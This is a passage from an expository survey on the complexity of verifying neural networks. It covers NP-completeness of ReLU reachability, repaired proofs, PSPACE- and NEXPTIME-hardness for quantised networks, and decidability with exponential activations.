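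The same argument works for any formula. If an assignment makes the formula true, the corresponding input gives y = m and makes every test value 0. Conversely, suppose some input produces an output in the target set. The tests force each coordinate to be 0 or 1, so the input is an assignment. Since y = m, every clause output is 1, so every clause has a true literal. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + 2m ReLU neurons, and a computer can write down the network in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for reachability would therefore give one for 3-SAT, and P would equal NP.

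The translation is also used to create benchmark problems for verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes 96 of them, each a ReLU network built from a logic formula.

### A true claim with a flawed first proof

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the solver of that name, claims that the problem is NP-complete. The proof in its appendix has a gap in the argument for membership in NP and another in the argument for NP-hardness. The membership argument uses a witness as the short proof but does not bound the witness's length.

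The hardness proof by Katz and colleagues uses a different test for 0 and 1, which computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small number ε and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. They state that an x in [0, 1] passes only if it is within ε of 0 or of 1, but every x in [0, 1] passes if ε is at most 1/2. For example, with ε = 0.1, the input x = 0.5 gives ReLU(−0.4) + ReLU(−0.4) = 0, which passes. The input with 1/2 in every place therefore passes too, and the reduction as printed produces a yes for every formula.

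A later proof by Ruan and colleagues had a different problem. It used the sign function, which keeps only whether a number is positive, negative or zero, and treated all negative numbers as "false". This fails when the network adds numbers, because −3 and −1 have the same sign, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1, which do not.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out these flaws and repaired both halves of the 2017 proof, using the activation pattern for membership and the test with 1/2 for hardness. They never doubted the claim itself. While their paper was being published, Katz and colleagues published an extended version of the 2017 paper, which fixed the hardness half slightly differently but still lacked the bound on the witness. Sälzer and Lange gave that bound in their 2022 paper, so the witness originally chosen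 for a yes answer does work.

### How simple a hard network can be

One might hope that verification is only hard for deep networks or for unusual weights. Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and a single output are enough for NP-hardness. They combine the tests and the clauses into

y = Σ [ReLU(1/2 − xi) + ReLU(xi − 1/2)] − Σ ReLU(1 − sj),

where the first sum runs over the n variables and the second over the m clauses. For inputs in [0, 1], the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative, and it is 0 only if every clause sum is at least 1. So y = n/2 holds exactly for the assignments that make the formula true. In the example with three variables the target is 3/2. The input (1, 0, 0) gives 3/2, (1, 1, 0) gives 3/2 − 1 = 1/2, and (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) gives 0.

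The problem also stays NP-hard if each ReLU neuron has only one input, as long as the network may contain identity neurons. In the reduction for this version, ReLU neurons appear only in the tests that force each network input to be 0 or 1, and the target set requires each clause sum to be at least 1. Without the tests, this would be an ordinary linear program, so the hardness comes entirely from restricting the inputs to 0 or 1. The same restriction makes integer programming harder than linear programming.

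The problem also remains NP-hard if all weights and biases must be −c, 0 or d, for any fixed positive fractions c and d, although the construction then needs eight layers and two inputs per variable. If c = d = 1, for example, the test becomes 1 − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which is 0 exactly when x is 1 or −1, so these two numbers now represent "true" and "false". Even the weight 0 is unnecessary if c = d and the specifications may use arbitrary linear inequalities. Because the gadgets need so little precision, verifying quantised networks against linear specifications is also NP-complete, as Alsmann and colleagues prove. All these constructions use at least one input per variable, but *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a whole assignment in the base-4 digits of a single number.

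These are all worst-case results. Katz and colleagues expected their solver to perform poorly in the worst case, but in their experiments it could ignore many of the ReLU neurons, which cut the search space by a factor of ten or more.

### Other activation functions

The argument for membership in NP works for any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces with rational coefficients, because the short proof can record which piece each neuron uses. *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2023) proves that the problem is NP-complete for every such function that isn't linear. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0, is a common example. Wurm also proves NP-hardness for almost every other activation function in use, including all non-linear ones that are continuous on some interval. Replacing ReLU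 with a smooth function therefore doesn't make exact verification easy.

Reachability may be harder when the activation function is curved. A curved function has no straight pieces, so the activation pattern no longer turns the problem into a linear program. Wurm shows that with any non-linear polynomial as the activation function, such as x², reachability is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem defines a complexity class called the existential theory of the reals, which lies between NP and PSPACE and which most theorists believe is larger than NP. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of problems related to the class, includes neural network reachability for this reason.

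Reachability is NP-hard for networks that use the exponential function or any of several S-shaped functions as their activation function. For the exponential function, nobody knew in 2023 whether any algorithm could solve the problem.

### Why safe networks probably lack short proofs

Since reachability is NP-complete, deciding whether a safety property holds is coNP-complete. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for ReLU networks. It also proves that deciding several kinds of robustness, and deciding whether two networks compute the same function, are coNP-complete.

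One witness proves that a network is unsafe. The most direct proof that a network is safe shows, for every activation pattern, that the corresponding linear program has no solution. Each of these steps is short, because a weighted sum of the constraints gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. But a network with s neurons can have up to 2^s patterns, or about 2·10^90 for 300 neurons.

Even proofs that avoid going through all the patterns probably can't be short for every safe network. The reduction turns any 3-SAT formula into a network that is safe exactly when no assignment makes the formula true, so a proof that the network is safe also proves that the formula has no satisfying assignment. If every safe network had a proof of polynomial length that a computer could check in polynomial time, NP would therefore equal coNP. Most theorists believe the two classes differ. If they do, any given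 proof system leaves some safe networks without a short proof, however much computing power goes into the search.

Many networks do have short proofs. For the small network with two ReLU neurons, the one-line argument shows that y is at most 4 for all four activation patterns at once.

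## The proof that verifying quantised networks can be PSPACE-hard

With exact arithmetic and linear specifications, every yes answer has a witness of polynomial length, and the reachability problem is in NP. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) prove PSPACE-hardness for a version in which even the shortest witness can be exponentially long.

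Their theorem is about networks that run in fixed-point arithmetic, with a bit-vector specification on the outputs and all bit-widths written in binary. It holds even if the network's inputs are unrestricted. Alsmann and colleagues point out that people often misunderstand the theorem, which gives only a lower bound.

### How a quantised layer computes

Fixed-point arithmetic stores a fraction as a whole number with an agreed position for the binary point. The eight bits 00011000 are 24 as a whole number, so with four places after the point they stand for 24/16 = 1.5. The hardware then only has to calculate with whole numbers.

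Each neuron in the model has weights w1, w2, …, a bias b, a shift s and a cut-off N. It receives whole numbers x1, x2, … from the previous layer and computes its output y in three steps:

1. Weighted sum: a = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b
2. Shift and round down: c = ⌊a / 2^s⌋
3. Clip: y = max(0, min(2^N − 1, c))

Dividing by 2^s and rounding down drops the last s binary digits of a. Clipping replaces negative numbers with 0, as ReLU does, and caps y at the largest number that fits into N bits.

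Suppose the inputs are 6 and 2, the weights 3 and 5, and the bias 1. The sum is 29, or 11101 in binary. A shift of 2 drops the last two digits and leaves 111, which is 7. If N = 3, the largest possible output is 7, so clipping changes nothing and y = 7. With a shift of 1, step 2 would give 14, and clipping would reduce it to 7.

In ordinary quantised networks, which use perhaps 4 to 8 bits per number, the shift restores the scale after a multiplication. The product of two numbers with four places after the point has eight, so the neuron drops four. The hardness proof uses the same three steps on far wider numbers, where the shift moves bits from one position to another.

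### Quantified formulas as a search for truth tables

The proof is a reduction from the standard PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. A variable is universal if "for every" introduces it and existential if "there is" does. Let the formula have n variables, k of them universal, and let φ be the part that follows the quantifiers.

In "for every x1 there is x2 such that φ", the right value of x2 may depend on x1. A truth table can record this dependence. If u universal variables come before an existential variable, its table has one entry for each combination of their values, which makes 2^u entries, at most 2^k.

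A quantified formula is true exactly when one can choose a table for each existential variable so that φ comes out true for all 2^k combinations of the universal variables. Chew and Peitl (2025), in *Better Extension Variables in DQBF via Independence*, give this as an alternative definition of truth for such formulas. (Logicians call the function in each table a Skolem function.)

The two-player game described earlier shows why the two definitions agree. If the formula is true, the player who sets the existential variables always has a winning move. We can therefore go through these variables from left to right and fill each one's table with a winning move for every combination of earlier universal values. The move may also depend on the player's own earlier moves, but the universal values and the earlier tables determine those. Conversely, tables that make φ true for all universal values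 give the player a winning strategy.

In the formula "for every x1 there is x2 such that for every x3 there is x4 such that φ", the table for x2 has two entries and the table for x4 has four. The formula is true if some choice of these six bits passes all four checks, one for each setting of x1 and x3.

### One number for all the cases

Henzinger and colleagues fit a whole table into a single number by making the numbers in the network 2^k bits wide. They put the 2^k combinations of universal values in a fixed order and assign one bit position to each. A number then holds the value of one variable in every case at once. With three universal variables the width is 8, and the universal variables have these patterns:

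| Universal variable | Value in cases 1 to 8 |
| --- | --- |
| first | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| second | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 |
| third | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 |

Each column is one case. In case 4, for example, the first two variables are 1 and the third is 0. The eight columns all differ, so they cover all eight combinations.

An existential variable may use any table that does not depend on universal variables later in the formula. Because the first universal variable changes fastest in this order, the bits of an existential variable that comes after u universal variables must repeat every 2^u positions. For example, a variable that comes after only the first universal variable has a table with two entries, a and b, so its 8-bit number must be abababab.

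The specification then evaluates φ with bitwise AND, OR and NOT. These operations act on each bit position separately, so applying them to the wide numbers gives another wide number, in which each bit is the truth value of φ in one case. The specification requires this number to consist entirely of ones. This single equation replaces all the "for every" quantifiers, and the search for a network input replaces the "there is" quantifiers.

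The idea predates the theorem about networks. In 2012, Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere used it in *On the Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width* to prove a hardness result for bit-vector formulas. They note that the patterns in the table are known as binary magic numbers.

### Building the patterns with shifts

The network has to produce the universal patterns and copy the tables to full width. It can't store the patterns as biases, since each one has 2^k bits and writing it out would make the problem exponentially long. It can't compute them from short biases either. Each layer increases the number of digits by roughly the length of its weights, so a short network can't produce a number with 2^k digits from the input 0.

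The construction therefore starts from a free input g and uses the specification to force g to be all ones. (The sketch in the conference paper describes a gadget that returns all ones on any input. In the full proof, which is in the technical report, the specification does this work.) The gadget has three output neurons:

- y is g itself.
- y′ is g shifted by 2^k − 1 places, which leaves only its leading bit.
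- y″ is g shifted by one place.

The specification requires y′ = 1, so the leading bit of g is 1. It also requires (y″ AND y) = y″, which means that y has a 1 wherever y″ does. Since y″ is y shifted one place to the right, any bit directly to the right of a 1 in g is also 1. The leading bit is 1, so all the bits must be 1.

Henzinger and colleagues use this gadget because the all-ones number is too long to write into the specification digit by digit. Kovásznai and colleagues write the same number more briefly as NOT 0, so the specification could instead require y = NOT 0. The network would still need g as an input, because it builds everything else from g.

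For a universal variable with u other universal variables before it, the network makes one block of the pattern and then copies it:

1. It shifts the all-ones number by 2^u places and by 2·2^u places, and subtracts the second result from the first. This leaves 2^u zeros, then 2^u ones, then zeros.
2. It shifts this number by the length of the block, 2·2^u places, and adds the shifted copy to the original. The number now starts with two blocks.
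3. It repeats step 2 with a shift twice as long each time, until the blocks fill the whole width. This takes k − u − 1 doublings in all.

At width 8, the second universal variable has u = 1. Shifting 11111111 by 2 and by 4 gives 00111111 and 00001111, and the difference is 00110000. One doubling adds 00000011 and gives 00110011, the pattern in the table.

Each existential variable has its own free input z. The first 2^u bits of z hold the truth table, and the others must be 0. To enforce this, the network shifts the all-ones number by 2^u places to get h, which has ones exactly where z must have zeros. The specification then requires z = (z AND NOT h). Next, k − u doublings copy the table to full width. At width 8 with u = 1, they turn ab000000 into abab0000 and then into abababab.

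The appendix of the technical report contains three misprints, which are easy to correct and do not affect the theorem. Step 1 gives the longer shift as 2^(2u) instead of 2·2^u, and the two are equal only for u = 1. The copying shifts are given as u + j instead of 2^(u+j), where j counts the doublings. The proof of correctness sets g to 0 instead of all ones.

With these corrections the reduction works in both directions. If the quantified formula is true, the network's output meets the specification when the input is the formula's truth tables and the all-ones number. If some input meets the specification, the first 2^u bits of each z form a truth table, and together the tables make φ true in every case.

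The specification in this construction describes the target set T, so a true formula corresponds to a yes answer to the reachability problem. The matching safety property holds exactly when the formula is false. Checking the safety property is also PSPACE-hard, because a PSPACE algorithm can reverse its answer without using more memory.

### Two formulas at width 2

With a single universal variable the numbers are only two bits wide, and one can follow the whole construction by hand. Let φ be x1 XOR x2, which is true when the two variables differ. (The specification can write XOR with AND, OR and NOT.)

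In the formula "for every x1 there is x2 such that x1 XOR x2", the free input g must be 11 in binary, or 3. The universal variable x1 has u = 0, so the network shifts g by one place and by two places, which gives ⌊3/2⌋ = 1 and ⌊3/4⌋ = 0. The difference is 1, or 01 in binary. These two bits are already the full pattern for x1, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

For x2, u = 1, so its table has two entries and fills the whole width. The number h is 11 shifted by two places, or 00, and puts no restriction on z. That leaves four tables to try:

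| Table for x2 | 01 XOR table | All ones? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 01 | no |
| 01 | 00 | no |
| 10 | 11 | yes |
| 11 | 10 | no |

The table 10 passes. It sets x2 to 1 when x1 is 0 and to 0 when x1 is 1, so x2 is always the opposite of x1 and the formula is true. The inputs g = 11 and z = 10 are the witness for the reachability problem.

Swapping the quantifiers gives "there is x2 such that for every x1, x1 XOR x2". No universal variable comes before x2, so u = 0 and the table has a single entry. The number h is 11 shifted by one place, which is 01, and the condition z = (z AND NOT h) allows only z = 00 and z = 10. One doubling copies the entry into the second position. This turns z = 10 into 2 + ⌊2/2⌋ = 3, or 11 in binary, and leaves z = 00 unchanged.

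| Input z | Value of x2 in both cases | 01 XOR x2 | All ones? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 00 | 01 | no |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | no |

Neither choice works, so the answer to the reachability problem is no and the formula is false. The function φ and the pattern for x1 are the same as before; only the copying step has changed, and it removes the one table that would have worked.

### Why the written problem stays short

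The wide numbers appear only when the network runs, so the reduction never has to write them down. The written problem contains the weights, which are 1, 0 or −1, and the bit-widths, cut-offs and shifts. Each bit-width, cut-off and shift is at most 2^k, so it takes at most k + 1 binary digits.

Henzinger and colleagues bound the length of the network's description by a multiple of n³, and the length of the specification by a multiple of n times the length of φ. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, 50 of them universal. Each doubling takes three neurons, so a gadget needs roughly 150 and the whole network about 15,000, not counting neurons that only pass a number to the next layer. The description would fit easily into an ordinary file, but a single number in the running network would have 2^50 bits and take up about 140 terabytes.

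Kovásznai and colleagues give a smaller example of the same effect from ordinary software verification. They use a 138-byte file to encode the question of whether x + y always equals y + x for two numbers of a million bits each. Solvers usually translate such questions into a circuit that works on single bits. With most of the solver's simplifications switched off, the circuit took up 103 megabytes and the logic formula made from it a gigabyte. Increasing the length to ten million bits would add only two bytes to the file, but the tools could no longer handle the translation.

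### Why the shifts matter

Henzinger and colleagues note that finding bit-vectors that satisfy a specification is in NP if no network is involved, and conclude that the additional hardness comes from the network. Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere, in *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics*, make it possible to be more exact about which part of the network is responsible. They study the specification language by itself and add shifts to it:

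| Operations allowed besides equality and bitwise logic | Deciding whether a formula has a solution |
| --- | --- |
| none | NP-complete |
| shift by one place | PSPACE-complete |
| shift by any constant | NEXPTIME-complete |

Without shifts, bits at different positions never affect each other. If two bit-vectors differ, one position is enough to show it. One can therefore keep one such position for each equality that fails and delete most of the others without changing which equalities hold. So, after some preparation to remove constants, a formula with a million-bit solution also has one no wider than the formula is long, and that solution is a short proof that the formula can be satisfied.

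Shifts connect the positions. The theorem's specification language has no shift operation, but a neuron can output a shifted copy of its input, which the specification can then compare with the original.

Shifts by one place are enough for PSPACE-hardness. Fröhlich and colleagues order the cases so that the last universal variable changes fastest. The positions at which an existential variable must keep its value are then next to each other, so comparing neighbours is enough. They also define the universal patterns by comparing neighbours, requiring each column, read as a binary number, to be one more than the column before it. A neuron can also shift by one place, so the hardness result doesn't depend on the enormous shifts in the construction by Henzinger and colleagues.

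### What the authors say about the limits of the theorem

Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their specification language can express more than people usually need. Most properties in practice are combinations of linear inequalities, which the language can express if the network does part of the computation. To require a1·y1 + … + am·ym + b ≥ 0 with whole-number coefficients, we can add an output neuron that computes the negative of the left-hand side with no shift. Clipping makes its output 0 exactly when the inequality holds, so the specification only has to require that this output is 0. (Henzinger and colleagues check a sign bit instead.) The language also allows logical operations on entire bit-vectors. Combinations of inequalities don't need these operations, but the proof relies on them to evaluate φ in all 2^k cases at once.

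They also suggest that the theorem helps explain why tools for quantised networks lagged behind those for networks with exact arithmetic. The proof gives little support for this, since it needs numbers with 2^k bits, while the network in their experiments used 6-bit quantisation.

Henzinger and colleagues also show that the problem is in NEXPTIME. A witness has at most exponentially many bits, and a computer can run the network on it and check the specification in exponential time. They leave open the problem's exact complexity between PSPACE-hardness and this upper bound.

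The older work on bit-vectors settles the question for their model. A dependency quantified Boolean formula lists, for each existential variable, the universal variables it may depend on. One variable may depend only on x1, for example, and another only on x2, which no left-to-right order of quantifiers can express. Deciding whether such a formula is true is NEXPTIME-complete. To stop an existential variable with bits E from depending on a universal variable with pattern U, Kovásznai and colleagues require

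(E AND U) = ((E shifted by d) AND U),

where d is the length of each run of zeros in U. With U = 0011, d = 2 and E = abcd, this says that cd must equal ab, so changing the universal variable doesn't change the existential one.

A single neuron can output E shifted by d, because the problem states d in binary. One such neuron for each forbidden dependence, together with the universal patterns from before, can encode any dependency quantified Boolean formula. The problem as Henzinger and colleagues define it is therefore NEXPTIME-hard and, with their upper bound, it is NEXPTIME-complete. So it has no polynomial-time algorithm, which PSPACE-hardness alone would not prove.

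This stronger result depends on the very long shifts. In the model of Alsmann and colleagues, a neuron can shift only by multiplying by a fraction such as 1/2 or 1/4. A shift by d places in one step would need a weight with about d binary digits, so the argument doesn't apply to that model.

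## Which assumptions the PSPACE result needs

The PSPACE-hardness theorem for quantised networks assumes that the property is a bit-vector specification and that the bit-width is written in binary. People who cite the theorem often leave out one of these assumptions. For instance, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a result about realistic implementations of ReLU, and mentions the bit-vector specification but not the binary bit-width. Alsmann and colleagues find that the problem is in NP without either one of the two assumptions.

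### Three kinds of network, two kinds of specification

Their classification depends on how a network comes with its arithmetic:

- A rational network has fractions as weights and computes with them exactly, as in the standard problem.
- An already quantised network has weights stored in the same format in which it runs.
- A dynamically quantised network has fractions as weights and a separate instruction, such as "run this with 16 bits". The weights and all intermediate results are then rounded to that format.

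| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | NP-complete | – |
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, floating-point with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

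(The proofs for dynamically quantised networks have two gaps, which come up below. Neither affects the other rows.)

In an already quantised network, each weight takes b bits to write down, so the bit-width b can't exceed the length of the problem. A witness has b bits per input, so it is short, and one can check it by running the network on it. The property can be linear or bitwise, as long as a computer can check it quickly.

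This argument fails under dynamic quantisation. Specifying a precision of 2^40 bits takes only 41 binary digits, but a witness may then need 2^40 bits per input.

### Numbers of 137 gigabytes

For a formula with 40 universal variables, the reduction needs numbers 2^40 bits wide, or about 137 gigabytes each. Deployed networks use roughly 4 to 32 bits. Henzinger and colleagues mention that Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 for 8-bit networks. The sums inside a neuron are wider than its inputs, but not by much. By Henzinger and colleagues' formula, adding 784 products of 8-bit numbers takes at most 27 bits, which fits in an ordinary 32-bit register.

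At width 32, the construction has room for only five universal variables, because 2^5 = 32. Deciding formulas with five universal variables is in NP, because writing out all 32 cases, with a separate copy of each existential variable wherever its value may differ, gives an ordinary satisfiability problem. The problem therefore isn't PSPACE-hard unless NP equals PSPACE.

The same thing happens to bit-vector formulas when no network is involved. Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere (2015), in *Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics*, show that deciding whether a quantifier-free formula has a solution is NP-complete if its widths are written in unary, even if the formula uses shifts, multiplication and division. With widths in binary, the problem becomes NEXPTIME-complete. They also show that this jump doesn't happen for a family of formulas if the widths and shift distances stay below some fixed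 polynomial in the number of such values in each formula. Any family with widths and shift distances of at most 32 meets this condition.

So the theorem describes what happens as the numbers get exponentially wide. It doesn't describe what happens to 8-bit networks as they get more neurons. For those, the problem is NP-complete. (The hardness proof by Alsmann and colleagues adds up all the clause outputs, so it needs more bits for longer formulas. But one can instead combine clause outputs a and b two at a time with ReLU(a + b − 1), which never exceeds 1.)

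### Is the network or the specification responsible?

Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the quantised network, since bit-vector specifications by themselves stay in NP. Alsmann and colleagues instead attribute it to the specification language, pointing out that quantised networks with linear specifications stay in NP.

Each of these observations shows only that one ingredient isn't enough by itself. The results on shifts in the last section showed that the network contributes a way to move bits.

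A network can shift a number's bits to the left without rounding. Fröhlich and colleagues note that satisfiability is already PSPACE-complete for formulas with bitwise operations, equality and addition. Addition is enough because x + x is x shifted one place to the left. Every network computes weighted sums, so a neuron with a weight of 2 can perform this shift.

As for the specification, Alsmann and colleagues emphasise that linear specifications describe convex sets, while bit-vector specifications can also describe non-convex ones. I​sn't non-convexity enough, then? A construction by Isac and colleagues suggests that it is not. They show how to move any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" into a network that computes exactly. Suppose the neurons a and b are at least 0 exactly when conditions A and B hold. Then

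−ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b)

is at least 0 exactly when both conditions hold. For "not A", they add an input ε between 0 and 1, with 0 itself excluded, and compute −a − ε. Some choice of ε makes this at least 0 exactly when a is negative. "Or" can be built from "and" and "not". The network grows only in proportion to the length of the specification, so for exact ReLU networks the problem stays in NP, although the specification may describe a non-convex set. What the PSPACE proof uses is the ability of a bit-vector specification to check every case of a quantified formula in one equation.

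The hardness result therefore needs a network that moves bits, a specification that compares them position by position, and numbers whose bit length is exponential in the length of the problem description.

Alsmann and colleagues reuse the lower bound without adapting the construction to their own model, in which neurons have no separate shift distances. The PSPACE-hardness still holds, because shifts by one place are enough for it. But the difference between the models explains how the problem can be NEXPTIME-complete in the model of Henzinger and colleagues and be listed as PSPACE-complete in the table.

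### Checking a witness without storing it

Alsmann and colleagues prove the PSPACE upper bound with an automaton that reads the inputs and outputs one bit position at a time, starting with the lowest, much as one does addition by hand. This lets the algorithm handle witnesses that can be exponentially long using only polynomial memory.

Take a neuron that computes y = 3x, and let x be 0101 in binary, or 5:

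| Bit of x, lowest first | 3 × bit + carry | Bit of y | New carry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 1111, or 15. The carry never exceeds 2 in this calculation, however wide x is. The automaton can therefore discard each bit after processing it. It has to store one carry per sum, some rounding information, the current position, and a guess about whether each neuron is on or off. A position between 1 and 2^40 takes about 40 bits to store. When the automaton reaches the sign bits, it checks whether its guesses were right. A second automaton checks the specification in the same pass, using one flag per equation to record whether the two sides have differed so far.

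The combined automaton has exponentially many states, so the algorithm never writes it out. It only needs to decide whether some sequence of bits leads from the starting state to an accepting one. To check whether a path of at most 2^m steps connects two states, it can try every state as the midpoint and check the two halves one after the other, using the same memory for both. It then needs to store only about m states at once.

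Floating-point numbers are difficult to handle because they have to be aligned before they can be added. If one number has an exponent 1,000 higher than another, the smaller one must be shifted by 1,000 places, and the automaton has to store the bits in between. With a constant exponent width, the largest possible shift is also constant. For example, bfloat16 and float32 both have 8-bit exponents, so the exponents of two normal numbers differ by at most 253 in either format. If the exponent width can grow, the automaton may need exponential memory. Alsmann and colleagues leave open whether another method would avoid this or the problem is harder than PSPACE.

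The argument has a gap even for fixed-point numbers. Carries stay small if each weight has few binary digits, as 3 and 5/8 do. But 1/3 is 0.010101… in binary, and a format with f places after the point keeps f of these digits. The proof shows how to compute any one digit of such a weight quickly, but it doesn't show how to multiply a wide number by the whole weight while keeping carries small.

A small example shows that this matters. Consider a network that computes

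y = x − 3·(x/3).

With four binary places after the point, the format stores 1/3 as 5/16. For x = 12, the network computes 12 · 5/16 = 3.75 and then y = 12 − 11.25 = 0.75. In binary, the input is 1100 and the output is 0.1100, so the network has shifted its input four places to the right. For every even f, the network shifts whole-number inputs by f places, because the stored value of 1/3 is too small by exactly 1/(3·2^f). If the format has 2^40 places after the point, the same few symbols describe a shift by 2^40 places.

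Very long shifts raise the complexity of bit-vector logic from PSPACE to NEXPTIME, so dynamically quantised networks with arbitrary fractions as weights could be harder than the table indicates. The upper bound looks secure for weights with short binary expansions. Fröhlich and colleagues reach the same bound differently, by showing that bitwise logic with shifts by one place stays in PSPACE when extended with addition, comparisons and multiplication by constants.

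### Linear specifications with very wide inputs

The other gap concerns linear specifications for dynamically quantised networks. Here too a witness could have 2^40 bits, so Alsmann and colleagues need to show that a short one exists. They argue that once the activation pattern is fixed, the network and the specification form a linear program, which has a short solution if it has one at all.

But a network that rounds isn't affine on its linear regions. Suppose the format has one binary digit after the point and rounds down, and the network computes x − 2·(x/2). In exact arithmetic the output is always 0. For x = 0.5, the format rounds x/2 = 0.25 down to 0, so the output is 0.5. If the specification requires an output of at least 0.5, then x = 0.5 is a witness for the network as run, although the linear program has no solution. The proof also assumes that quantising the network takes polynomial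 time, which isn't true if quantising means writing out 2^40 digits of 1/3.

Part of this can be repaired by writing rounding as linear constraints on integers. For whole numbers, r is z/2 rounded down exactly when 2r ≤ z ≤ 2r + 1. Adding such constraints turns the linear program into an integer program, and an integer program that has a solution also has one of polynomial length, as a linear program does. This works for weights with short expansions and formats with few places after the point, as long as no number overflows. The remaining cases need another argument, but they are unlike any networks people build, and at ordinary bit-widths the simpler proof for already quantised networks applies.

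### Exact arithmetic and Tarski's problem

All the problems in the table are decidable: an algorithm exists that always finds the answer, even if it takes very long. With exact real arithmetic and curved activation functions, this is no longer certain. Two common examples are

σ(x) = e^x / (e^x + 1) and tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)).

σ is usually called the sigmoid function. (Transformers use exponentials too, in an operation called softmax.)

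In the 1950s the logician Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide the truth of every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison, the exponential function, "for every" and "there is". Such an algorithm exists for statements without the exponential function. Isac and colleagues prove that the algorithm Tarski asked about exists if and only if verification is decidable for networks that may combine ReLU, σ, tanh and a rarer function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

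One direction is easy because an algorithm for Tarski's problem can treat a neuron y = σ(x) as the equation (e^x + 1)·y = e^x, and can treat the other functions similarly.

For the other direction, one has to express multiplication and exponentials using only neurons and linear constraints. The main step is to build the natural logarithm. If x is greater than 1, ln(x) is simply NLReLU(x − 1). If x is between 0 and 1, the specification can require that σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x, and then

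ln(x) = a − 2b + NLReLU(x).

For x = 1/2, this gives a = 0, b ≈ 0.549 and NLReLU(1/2) ≈ 0.405, so the right-hand side is about −0.693, which is ln(1/2). Logarithms then let us define multiplication, because for positive numbers c = a·b exactly when ln(c) = ln(a) + ln(b). With logarithms and multiplication, we can define the function e^(1/(1+x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie showed that an algorithm for deciding statements with this bounded function would be enough to solve Tarski's problem.

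This second direction depends on NLReLU. For networks with only σ and tanh, verification could be decidable even if the answer to Tarski's question is no. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Ivanov and colleagues that verification is decidable for networks with one hidden layer of such neurons.

Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the answer to Tarski's question is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This number theory conjecture limits which polynomial equations can hold between numbers and their exponentials. An algorithm needs a limit of this kind to recognise when an expression is exactly 0, because computing more digits can only prove that it isn't. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, March 2026) gives a new proof that still assumes the conjecture. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) also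 describes decidability as a conjecture. If verification of these networks were undecidable, Schanuel's conjecture would be false.

For networks with polynomial activation functions such as x², reachability is as hard as the existential theory of the reals, which was known to lie in PSPACE. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by an OpenAI model, includes one that places a larger class of statements, those with "there is" followed by "for every", in the counting hierarchy. That hierarchy lies inside PSPACE, so reachability for these networks can be PSPACE-hard only if the counting hierarchy equals PSPACE.

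### Why a proof over the real numbers can fail on a chip

A network running on a real chip has only finitely many possible inputs, so Tarski's problem doesn't arise. But a proof about exact arithmetic may not apply to the network as run.

A property proved in exact arithmetic can fail in fixed-point arithmetic. An example is the network y = x − 3·(x/3), with x in [0, 15] and the safety property that y never exceeds 0.5. In exact arithmetic y is always 0, so a verifier will correctly prove the property. With four binary places after the point, 1/3 is stored as 5/16 and the property is false, because x = 12 gives y = 0.75. With eight places, 1/3 is stored as 85/256 and the property is true again, because y stays below 0.07.

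Henzinger and colleagues report that Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner constructed a network that likewise satisfies or violates its specification depending on the precision, and also observed such discrepancies in networks used in practice. The attack by Jia and Rinard exploits the much smaller differences between exact and floating-point arithmetic. A verifier that uses floating-point numbers can also accept a false property because of its own rounding errors.

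One remedy is to prove a slightly stronger property of the exact network. In the example with eight places, rounding changes the output by less than 0.07, so a proof that the exact output never exceeds 0.43 would guarantee that the output on the chip never exceeds 0.5. This requires a bound on the rounding error for the whole network, and the exact network has to satisfy the original property by at least that margin.

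The alternative is to verify the network exactly as it runs. In exact arithmetic the graph of a ReLU neuron has two straight pieces, but rounding and clipping turn it into a staircase, with 64 levels for a 6-bit output. Knowing which neurons are on then no longer reduces the problem to a linear program, so the usual methods lose their main advantage. Henzinger and colleagues instead translate the network into a bit-vector formula and pass it to a solver. They tested this on a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. When each pixel could change by at most 1, their method settled all 99 cases and the best earlier method settled 92. When each pixel could change by up to 4, their method settled 54 of 97 cases and the earlier one settled 1.

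## Few inputs, random noise and approximate answers

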